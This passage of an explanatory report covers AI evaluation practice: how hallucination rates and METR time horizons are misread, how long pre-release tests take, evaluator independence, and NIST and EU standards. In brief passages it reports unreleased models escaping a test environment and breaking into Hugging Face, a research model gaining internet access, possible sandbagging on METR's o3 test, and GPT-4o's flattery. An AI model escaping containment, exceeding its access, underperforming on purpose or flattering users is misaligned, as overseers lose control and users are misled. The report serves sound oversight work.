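| 600 | 236 | 24% | 28% |
| 790 | 124 | 12% | 14% |

The November announcement did not give GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy, so readers could not work out exactly what share of the questions it answered wrongly. But the announcement ranked the model second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%, so GPT-6.2 Astra answered at least about 12% of all the questions wrongly.

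A model with a higher hallucination rate can give fewer wrong answers. If another model gets 800 questions right and guesses wrongly on 140 of the other 200, its hallucination rate is 70%, but it gives 96 fewer wrong answers than the model that got 600 right.

The hallucination rate is still useful because, as Artificial Analysis (2025) explained when it introduced the benchmark, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question. The rate helps buyers who want a chatbot that admits when it doesn't know, but buyers who want to know how often users will receive false information also need the number of wrong answers.

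A journalist can turn the true figure into a false headline by leaving out "of the questions it did not answer correctly" and writing "ChatGPT makes up 59% of its answers". Something similar happened with an earlier model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had a rate of 91%. TechPlugged's *Gemini 3 Flash’s 91% Hallucination Rate Makes Trustworthy Answers Impossible* explains the measure correctly in the text, but many people would see only the headline. VICE's *Google’s Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* points out that the model also had the highest accuracy of any that Artificial Analysis had tested. But "Dishonest" in VICE's headline also goes too far, because a wrong answer counts the same in the formula whether the model was guessing or had learned a false fact in training.

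The label "hallucination rate" is also ambiguous because developers use it for other measures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI's launch page for the earlier GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again within about a day. For the same model, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51%. Both organisations found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 4.2% on OpenAI's measure and from 92% to 51% on Artificial Analysis's. But a buyer who compared one company's 4.2% with another's 51% would be comparing different tests. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report on the model gave barely any details of its test, not even the number of items.

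A clearer summary of the November result would be: "When GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer a hard factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time, rather than a partial answer or no answer. This is not the share of all its answers that were wrong." The word "hard" matters because Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy to show differences between models, so everyday questions may produce fewer errors.

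### What METR's hours measure

METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit, but people have misread it in several ways. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, or estimates the time where it has no reliable measurements. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

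Investors and company leaders follow the results closely. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*, describes executives changing strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can replace. According to the journalist Thompson, METR's staff have urged people to read less into it.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published a list of common misunderstandings by one of the main authors of the original study. One of the examples was Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The table combines that list with METR's later answers to frequent questions:

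| Misreading | METR's clarification |
|---|---|
| The model can work alone for almost five hours. | The hours measure how long a person would need. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. |
| It can do any five-hour job. | The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Horizons for visual computer use were 40–100 times shorter. |
| It can replace five hours of an employee's work. | The times are closer to those of a new hire or contractor who doesn't know the project. |
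| It can be trusted with tasks of up to five hours. | At the horizon it fails half the time, and some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. |
| It is clearly better than a model with a horizon of four and a half hours. | The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. |

Even the phrase "half the time" needs explanation. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager therefore can't assume that a second attempt will succeed if the first one fails.

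These clarifications have not always reached the people who see the chart. Three months after METR published its list of frequently asked questions, the *New York Times* article explaining what the chart measures still described the length of tasks that an agent could complete "reliably". In November, Newsroom America wrote that the original chart showed task lengths doubling every four months, but METR's long-run figure had been six to seven months. METR could make the first mistake less likely by including the 50% success rate in every sentence that gives a time horizon, as well as in the list.

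A longer horizon is also hard to translate into everyday terms. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A journalist who calls a model "ten times better" because its horizon is ten times longer is making a claim that METR did not make.

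The estimates also change when METR revises its methods. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This change is small compared with the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, but it could easily reverse a headline about which company leads. In May, METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

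METR has since added much longer tasks, as Newsroom America reports.

A summary of the Claude Opus 4.5 result for a minister could read: "Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that have checkable answers and would take a skilled person five hours, though the true figure could be from two to 20 hours. This does not mean it can do five hours of an ordinary employee's work."

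The second sentence matters because the difference may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. This comparison is a good argument against using the chart to predict how much office or research work AI can take over. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, so the title overstates the result.

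### Which caveats to keep

Researchers may object that short summaries leave out caveats that readers need. For example, the agency's three-sentence summary leaves out the six earlier prompts that staff tried and the nine answers on which the two caseworkers disagreed.

The agency can decide which caveats to include by asking whether each one could change the decision. Trying six prompts could not change it, because staff tried them on separate questions. The nine disputed answers might, because the chatbot got 176 answers right and needed 180 to reach 90%. If the agency counted at least four of the disputed answers as wrong, ruling those four correct would have brought the chatbot up to the requirement, and the disagreement belongs in the summary.

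Including every caveat in a technical document doesn't ensure that readers will take them into account. OpenAI stated on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra that the model's scores were "the maximum at any effort". A specialist would understand that the product most people use may do worse, but an ordinary customer probably wouldn't. More readers would have understood a plain sentence about this difference.

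The objection is stronger when the person choosing the caveats benefits from a good result. A developer could write a clear, accurate summary and still leave out the one limitation that matters to a buyer. Each sentence of the summary should therefore cite the part of the full report that supports it, so that a specialist can check what was included and what was left out. UK AISI records that the Network's members want the main findings to be clear to policymakers without excluding technical detail.

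The agency could also try out the summary before publishing it by asking five people from outside the team to explain in their own words what the test found and what they would do next. If two of them think the chatbot passed, the agency should rewrite the summary, even if every sentence is correct.

The Network's July 2026 guidance gives evaluators little help with explaining results to non-specialists, because it leaves interpretation out of scope. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance is for organisations that assess AI models for governments and businesses. Those clients are likely to ask what a score means. The guidance warns that summary statistics are not enough on their own, but it recommends keeping full logs, which won't help a minister understand a score of 88%.

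The Network could reasonably leave out advice on which results governments should accept. Whether 88% is good enough depends on the use and on how much risk the minister will accept, and an evaluator has no special authority to decide that. But an evaluator can explain, without knowing the use, that a 59% hallucination rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong, or that a model fails about half the time on tasks as long as its 50% time horizon. The Network could still advise on explanations like these.

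## Testing thoroughly before a release date

An evaluator needs weeks to tune the prompts, read the transcripts, check the judge and write a clear summary, and often somebody else sets the deadline. The benefits agency can postpone its chatbot's launch, but an outside evaluator who tests a new model before its release usually can't postpone anything, because the developer decides when access begins and when the model goes on sale.

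### Where the time goes

Suppose a third-party evaluator has four staff and 100 finished tasks, and wants to know how much a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Before anyone sends a prompt, the evaluator and the developer must agree on terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists security measures the agreement could include, such as staff vetting, company-managed devices and limits on each session. The evaluator then connects its tasks to the developer's service and confirms that the tools work and the settings reach the model.

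Elicitation is hard to hurry because staff have to read the results of one change before they choose the next. More computers can shorten the main runs, but people still have to score the attempts that software can't, look for faults and repeat the affected tasks. At the end, the developer checks the draft for confidential details and may want to fix problems the evaluator found. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for such fixes before publication.

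The evaluator might divide two weeks or eight weeks as follows. The figures are illustrative and count working days.

| Work | Two weeks | Eight weeks | What the shorter test loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and setup | 2 | 4 | A trial run on a public benchmark with known scores |
| Elicitation | 2 | 10 | All but one or two prompts and scaffolds |
| Main runs | 2 | 6 | Four of the five attempts at each task |
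| Scoring and reading | 1 | 6 | 250 of the 300 transcripts that staff would have read |
| Fault-finding and reruns | 1 | 6 | Repairs to broken tasks, which staff can only exclude |
| Retest of the final version | 0 | 3 | Evidence about the model that customers will get |
| Review and report | 2 | 5 | Comments from outside experts, and time to act on the findings |
| **Total** | **10** | **40** | |

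Less reading makes rare behaviour easy to miss. Suppose the model tries to break out of its test machine in 1% of attempts. The chance that a random sample of 50 transcripts contains at least one such attempt is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

or 39%. With 300 transcripts it is 95%.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar conclusions about real tests. With one to three weeks, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses using public benchmarks and basic red-teaming, but they usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or rerun what failed. The most likely error in a short test is therefore to miss abilities, although a rushed evaluator can also overestimate a model.

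### When the model changes during the test

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so an outside evaluator may receive a checkpoint, a version saved partway through training. If the developer then adds safety training, the final model may refuse tasks the checkpoint attempted. A new tool or a longer reasoning limit may let it solve tasks the checkpoint failed. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer testing periods make this problem worse, because the version evaluators receive 20 business days before release may differ too much from the released one.

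The eight-week schedule deals with this by testing an early version in depth and repeating the main runs on the final one. Even then, the evaluator has to be careful about claiming that nothing changed. Suppose the checkpoint solves 40 of the 100 tasks in one attempt each and the final version solves 46, with 11 tasks that only the final version solves and 5 that only the checkpoint solves. The gap is 6 percentage points, with a paired 95% interval from about −2 to 14, so the two versions could be equally able or the final one could be much better at cyberattacks. A developer needs a larger comparison than this to show that two versions are practically the same.

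### Shorter tests and late reports in 2025

On 11 April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. It cited eight people familiar with the company's testing. GPT-4, released in 2023, had been tested for six months, and one of its testers said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April.

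OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It also said that the checkpoints it tested were basically identical to the models it released. Automation helps with the main runs, but those take up only 6 of the 40 days in the schedule above. It does less to address the tester's point about GPT-4, because people can't automate a test for an ability they haven't thought of yet.

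Some developers also released models before their model reports were ready:

| Model | Release in 2025 | Model report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February | 25 February, when more customers got access |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August |

Google said its March release was experimental and that it would publish the report at general availability. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so didn't need a separate report. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, because staff may have finished testing and still been writing the report. But for six weeks, people had to decide whether to use Grok 4 without seeing the results.

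Outside evaluators still got little time for testing. Charnock and colleagues report that they had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5.

Evaluators also lacked information. Future of Life Institute (2026) quotes METR's warning that its test of o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Developers can provide some useful information with very little effort. In another case that Charnock and colleagues describe, OpenAI confirmed to METR that its own findings did not contradict METR's.

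### Longer access in 2026

Some outside evaluators got longer and deeper access in 2026, although much of it was for studying companies rather than testing one model before release. METR reports that its February and March assessment of four developers involved more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations. Its later assessment of Anthropic, which the company heavily redacted before publication, ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny.

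In September, leaders of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to that of its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late for some risks. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI model host Hugging Face. Testing the final version before its public release could not have prevented this. Final tests also reveal little about whether the company's own monitoring works. Apollo Research has an interest here because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

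On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they get too few resources or companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

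### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum. In September 2026 the forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with stricter conditions for embedded evaluators. The table compares the letter with AEF-1, drawing partly on Adan and colleagues' summary.

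| Subject | AEF-1 (2025) | Open letter (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Open-ended queries at least, and ideally the model's internals | The same as highly privileged employees have, except for customers' data |
| Time | Enough for a thorough assessment | No minimum |
| Resources | Enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests | Funding that continues after unflattering findings |
| Publication | The evaluator controls the scope, the methods and how it presents the results | Findings and evidence are public after a time-limited redaction process, for listed reasons only |
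| Independence | The developer has no organisational or financial control, and the evaluator discloses conflicts of interest | No ownership by AI companies, no other significant business with them and no payment that depends on the findings |

"Enough" time and access could mean very different things to a developer and an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues try to make the question of access more precise by defining three levels:

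| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's replies and minimal information about it | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Token probabilities, some internal activity, further training on the evaluator's own data and substantial information | A large rise in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to internal activity and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

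Deeper access gives the evaluator more ways to find a hidden ability, but it also creates more opportunities for leaks. An evaluator who works for several developers could accidentally pass one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions such as accounts that expire and connections that let evaluators study a model's internals while its weights stay on the developer's servers.

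Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's checklist question on independence covers evaluators who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a competitor, which leaves out people who have just left the developer or hope to join it. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. One member of METR's team at Anthropic was discussing a job there, but the correct answer to the checklist question was still "No". METR disclosed this conflict itself, in disclosures that Bak-Coleman links to, even though the question didn't require it.

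AEF-1 also doesn't expressly ban control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence about whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

An evaluator who wants to test a company's next model has a reason not to annoy the company, because it decides who gets access. Disclosure forms and longer lists of forbidden jobs don't remove this incentive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators, which would make any one relationship less important.

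### FrontierMath and the question of who pays

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, shows how funding can damage confidence in a test even if nobody has cheated. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding.

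It then emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said the contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI was building a separate set that OpenAI could not see.

Outsiders could not check the verbal agreement or tell whether OpenAI had used the problems in other ways, such as to decide which version of a model to develop further. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The lower score doesn't prove cheating, because the released model was different from the one announced in December, OpenAI may have let its version work for longer, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But if readers had known in December who paid for the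 benchmark and who held the answers, they could have treated the 25% score with more caution.

A company may well have good reasons to fund a math benchmark, since someone has to pay mathematicians to write the problems. The conflict of interest would have mattered less if Epoch AI had announced OpenAI's funding at the start, kept the solutions from OpenAI and run the first test of o3 itself.

Evaluators can reduce their dependence on developers' money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers provide access and free tokens. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a shared fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could start. The forum is an association of developers, so people outside it would need to choose the evaluators.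 The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) instead proposes a separate body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Either arrangement would make evaluators' pay depend less on pleasing a developer, but they would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

### What developers do with the results

More time for testing helps little if nobody acts on the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly linked any specific and proportionate response to the finding. A company may have fixed a fault without announcing the fix or crediting the evaluator, so the figure is better evidence of poor public accountability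 than of how many faults remain.

Developers sometimes change their schedules. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) describes this as the company's second training pause in three months.

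OpenAI's September pause shows that a company in close competition can stop important work for almost two weeks. But the pause followed an incident, and evaluation stopped along with training. It doesn't show that OpenAI would delay a launch because testers had found nothing yet and wanted another month.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. But employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

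### Making room for thorough tests

**Choosing what to test.** According to UK AISI's summary, INESIA advises starting with a light test, which suits an evaluator who can't get more time. In the two-week test, staff could run ten tasks of varying difficulty on the third day. If the model solves none, they should suspect a fault or poor elicitation before concluding that it is weak. If it solves all the easy ones, they can skip the remaining easy tasks and spend the time on hard ones. They should also leave out any test whose result wouldn't affect the release, and list in the report what they skipped.

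Evaluators who start testing during training can sign agreements, connect their tools and repair broken tasks while working with an early checkpoint, and keep the last weeks before release for the final model. Early tests may also reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still change the training. Early testing takes more staff time from both organisations, and some results will describe versions that the developer never releases.

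Charnock and colleagues report that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. This is four weeks, half the longer schedule above. A known minimum helps evaluators plan and saves them from negotiating the testing period every time. It could still be too short for a new kind of test and unnecessarily long for a small update.

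In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Sixty days is just enough for the eight-week schedule. The proposal addresses a risk that delaying public release would not, because a developer can use a model in its own research long before customers see it.

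Developers could also keep new models from all staff except those testing them for a fixed period. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models inside the labs haven't necessarily been through much safety testing (Gioino). OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. A review can end as soon as the evidence is good enough, but managers under pressure may decide too early that it is. A fixed delay is harder to cut short, but it may achieve nothing if nobody uses the time to test. Developers could combine the two by setting a minimum period and requiring a review at the end.

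A developer can release a model in stages, offering it to a small group first and widening access as evidence comes in. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. Staged release limits the harm from an early mistake if the developer can still withdraw the model. A developer cannot withdraw open weights, such as GPT-2's, after publishing them.

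Once a model is public, outside evaluators can test it without the developer's permission. METR, for example, evaluated DeepSeek-R1 without the company's involvement and published the results in March 2025, about six weeks after the model came out. Such tests can correct a developer's claims and cover the version that people use. But they come too late to prevent harm in the first weeks, and the product's filters may hide what the model can do.

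### The case for speed

A developer who spends eight weeks on tests while a rival spends two may lose customers to the less tested product. The public would then be no safer, and the careful developer would have less money for the next round of tests. This is a good reason to prefer a rule that covers every developer, like the one Amodei proposes, although a national law might not bind foreign rivals.

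Delay also keeps a good product from the people it would help. Suppose, using invented figures, that the benefits agency's chatbot would save £20,000 of staff time a week, and that six more weeks of testing would have a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cost claimants £2 million. The delay would cost £120,000 and have an expected benefit of £200,000, so the agency should wait. If the fault would cost only £500,000, the expected benefit falls to £50,000 and the agency should launch, perhaps with a small group of claimants.

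Some evidence about an AI system can be gathered only once people use it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become excessively flattering. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had produced good results, but none of the pre-release tests specifically measured flattery, so running them for longer would probably not have helped. However, some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI could have learned more by following up on their impressions.

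Test results also lose value during a delay before release. If the time horizons of the best models keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow by about 75% during a 90-day wait. The next models may then saturate a test that an evaluator spent the whole wait perfecting. Rapid progress is therefore a reason to prepare tests early and reuse the software between models. It's a weaker reason to release a particular model sooner, because that model's results would still describe it after the wait.

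The case for releasing quickly is strongest when a developer can easily reverse a mistake. OpenAI could replace the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but no developer can recall downloaded weights or undo an attack that a model has already helped to carry out. The eight-week test is therefore much easier to justify for cyber capabilities.

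## Checking an evaluation against standards and laws

An evaluator may need to check many rules and recommendations, including the European minimum of 20 business days. Breaking some of them can lead to a fine, while others are only advice. A supplier who confuses the two could follow a voluntary guide and still miss a legal duty.

### Law, codes, standards and guidance

The main law on AI testing is the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with "systemic risk" has to evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets large developers choose their own tests, but they have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how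 they take account of national and international standards.

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and use it as evidence that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Those who don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance in another way.

Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish formal standards. Following one is normally voluntary, even where it contains the word "shall". NIST explains in a draft it wrote for ISO's process that "shall" marks what a company must do to claim it conforms to the standard, and isn't an order from the US government. A law can give a standard more weight. In the EU, authorities presume that a company following a "harmonised" standard, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

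Guidance such as NIST AI 800-2 or the Network's July document has no legal force of its own, but a buyer can write it into a contract. NIST's centre for AI testing has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support evaluations during procurement. A voluntary test could therefore become a condition of a sale.

### Finding the documents that apply

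The relevant standards and laws depend on who is testing, what they are testing and where it will be sold or used. Suppose the benefits agency is in the United Kingdom, and the supplier of its chatbot also wants to sell to a benefits office in Ireland. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute like the EU's AI Act, so the British agency mainly has to consider equality and data protection law. The AI Act applies in Ireland. If the chatbot only answers questions, the main duty under the Act is to tell people they are talking to a machine.

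The same chatbot would become a high-risk system if the Irish office used it to assess who is eligible for benefits. The supplier would then have to test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance and suited to its purpose. The agency's early decision to exclude claims from the chatbot's job would simplify the test and also have legal consequences in Ireland.

| Who tests what | Binding law | Ways to show compliance | Useful guidance |
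|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a very large general-purpose model offered in the EU | AI Act, Article 55 | The EU code | The Network's guidance, NIST AI 800-2 |
| Supplier of a system that assesses benefit claims in Ireland | AI Act, high-risk rules | Harmonised European standards | ISO/IEC 42119 |
| British agency testing a chatbot that answers questions | Equality and data protection law | No AI-specific code or standard | Singapore's Starter Kit, NIST AI 800-2 |
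| Third-party evaluator hired by a developer | Mostly its contract, since the AI Act's duties fall on the developer | The developer's own route | The Network's guidance, AEF-1 |

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them because the supporting standards were late. For uses such as benefit claims, the rules would then apply from December 2027 at the latest. A supplier should check which date applies before planning its tests.

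### The nine practices of NIST AI 800-2

NIST released its draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft is for technical staff at companies that build, use or test AI systems, and NIST also invited comments from people who only read the results, such as procurement specialists. Its nine practices fall into three stages:

| Stage | Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
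| Objectives and benchmarks | 1.1 Define the objectives | Deciding, for example, whether average or worst-case behaviour matters |
| | 1.2 Select benchmarks | Checking that they serve the objective and looking for contamination |
| Running the test | 2.1 Design the protocol | Choosing prompts, the number of trials per item and an agent's budget |
| | 2.2 Write the code | Turning the protocol into software |
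| | 2.3 Run the test and track results | Keeping results that others can compare over time |
| | 2.4 Debug | Looking for common faults |
| Analysis and reporting | 3.1 Analyse the statistics | Separating variation between runs from variation between items |
| | 3.2 Share details and data | Considering the release of item-level results and transcripts |
| | 3.3 Report qualified claims | Stating the limits of each conclusion |

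The draft marks some of these steps, including the release of transcripts, as emerging practice. It also covers agents, which the Network left out of its own guidance. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a little-known group that works on AI standards, praises the draft's advice on limiting an agent's tokens, time and cost and deciding when to stop an open-ended task.

NIST seems not to have published a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026. Its list of the centre's publications doesn't include one, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the January draft. The Network still linked to the draft in July. An evaluator who cites AI 800-2 should call it an "initial public draft", since NIST may change the practices.

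NIST is also working on another kind of evaluation, studies of how much AI improves what people can do. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft about these studies, SP 2400-801. (SI stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST has begun to use in its titles.) Comments on the draft close on 22 February 2027.

### What critics found missing from the draft

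The National Fair Housing Alliance tested the draft by using it to examine whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas according to race. It concluded that the most important choices come in the first stage, when evaluators decide what to measure, and that a team could follow every later step carefully and still miss discrimination.

In their joint comments, the Alliance and 17 other civil society groups ask evaluators in fields such as housing and health care to test for two kinds of discrimination. The first is disparate treatment, in which otherwise identical inputs produce different outputs for different groups. The benefits agency could test for this by sending the same question under names common in different communities. The second, disparate impact, is harder to detect. A chatbot can apply the same rule to everyone and still serve one group worse, and changing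 the names would not reveal this. If it answered 92% of all questions correctly but only 80% of those about disability payments, people asking about those payments would get wrong answers two and a half times as often as claimants overall.

In the Alliance's own test, people who checked the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The test also exposed the risk that a provider might withdraw the LLM judge, which would break the whole evaluation, so the groups want evaluators to plan for a replacement.

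The Princeton University researchers want every task run several times, and they object that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They would also have agents rate their own confidence, which the draft doesn't mention. They warn that a wrong answer key is especially harmful to tests of confidence, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident as well as mistaken when the key marks it wrong. When they removed tasks with known errors from an airline benchmark, predictability scores rose for almost every agent.

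The Box Commons points out that people outside the technical team also use evaluation results. Insurers already use them to price cover for companies that run AI agents, and certifiers may use them to decide whether an agent passes. A certifier needs a pass mark, an independent evaluator and a secure record of who handled the evidence. The group also found no advice in the draft on when to repeat an evaluation after a model changes. The group has an interest in the matter because it promotes certification, but the draft does describe evaluation largely as a one-time exercise.

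These comments contain different suggestions, and adopting all of them would make a short guide much longer. Repeated runs fit easily into practice 2.1. Tests for discrimination require data and legal knowledge that vary by field, so separate guidance for housing or benefits would probably be more useful than another general practice.

### A tailored assessment and a blind test

In August 2026, NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), for organisations to use when no standard benchmark meets their needs. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework describes how to build an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The resulting assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", consists of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

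Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, lists the four stages, which the benefits agency might apply like this:

1. **Articulate and organise.** The agency wants to shorten telephone queues without misinforming anyone.
2. **Define and construct.** It chooses three Blocks: correct answers, costly errors and clarity. Its Events are the 200-question test, a set of long conversations and a supervised pilot. Its Tools include the marking guide and the software that keeps the logs.
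3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the Events and collects the data.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** It looks for conflicts, such as answers that caseworkers marked correct but claimants in the pilot misunderstood.

The method suits the agency because a single accuracy score would not show that conflict. But another agency could choose different Blocks, and then nobody could compare the two results. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

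NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) takes the opposite approach and gives every model the same hidden test. According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, outside organisations supply non-public datasets, each with a meaningful task, and developers submit models. NIST provides the metrics, runs the tests in an isolated environment and scores the results. The first tests, planned for August 2026, involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

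Because the data is hidden, developers and buyers have to rely on NIST to find faulty items. The programme is voluntary, so developers who expect a poor score can choose not to take part. It will expand in four phases, and PYMNTS reports that NIST warned against overinterpreting early results from so few tasks. The benefits agency would learn almost nothing from a good AITE score for analysing genomic images.

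The US government also tests models for more dangerous abilities. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking skills of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

### What Appendix 3 of the EU code requires

The EU code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. Under Appendix 3, as the Network notes, developers must show that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The code's glossary defines each term and gives examples of evidence:

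| Term | Meaning in the code | Examples of evidence | A fault that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is true in the test setting and doesn't come from a flawed method | Large enough samples, repeated runs, checks for contamination, close reading of transcripts | Virtual machines that can't reach a website the task requires |
| External validity | The result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test | A description of how the test differs from real conditions | A token limit far below what an attacker could afford |
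| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Successful repetition by a third party, or data and code supplied to the EU's AI Office | A missing record of how the software extracted answers |

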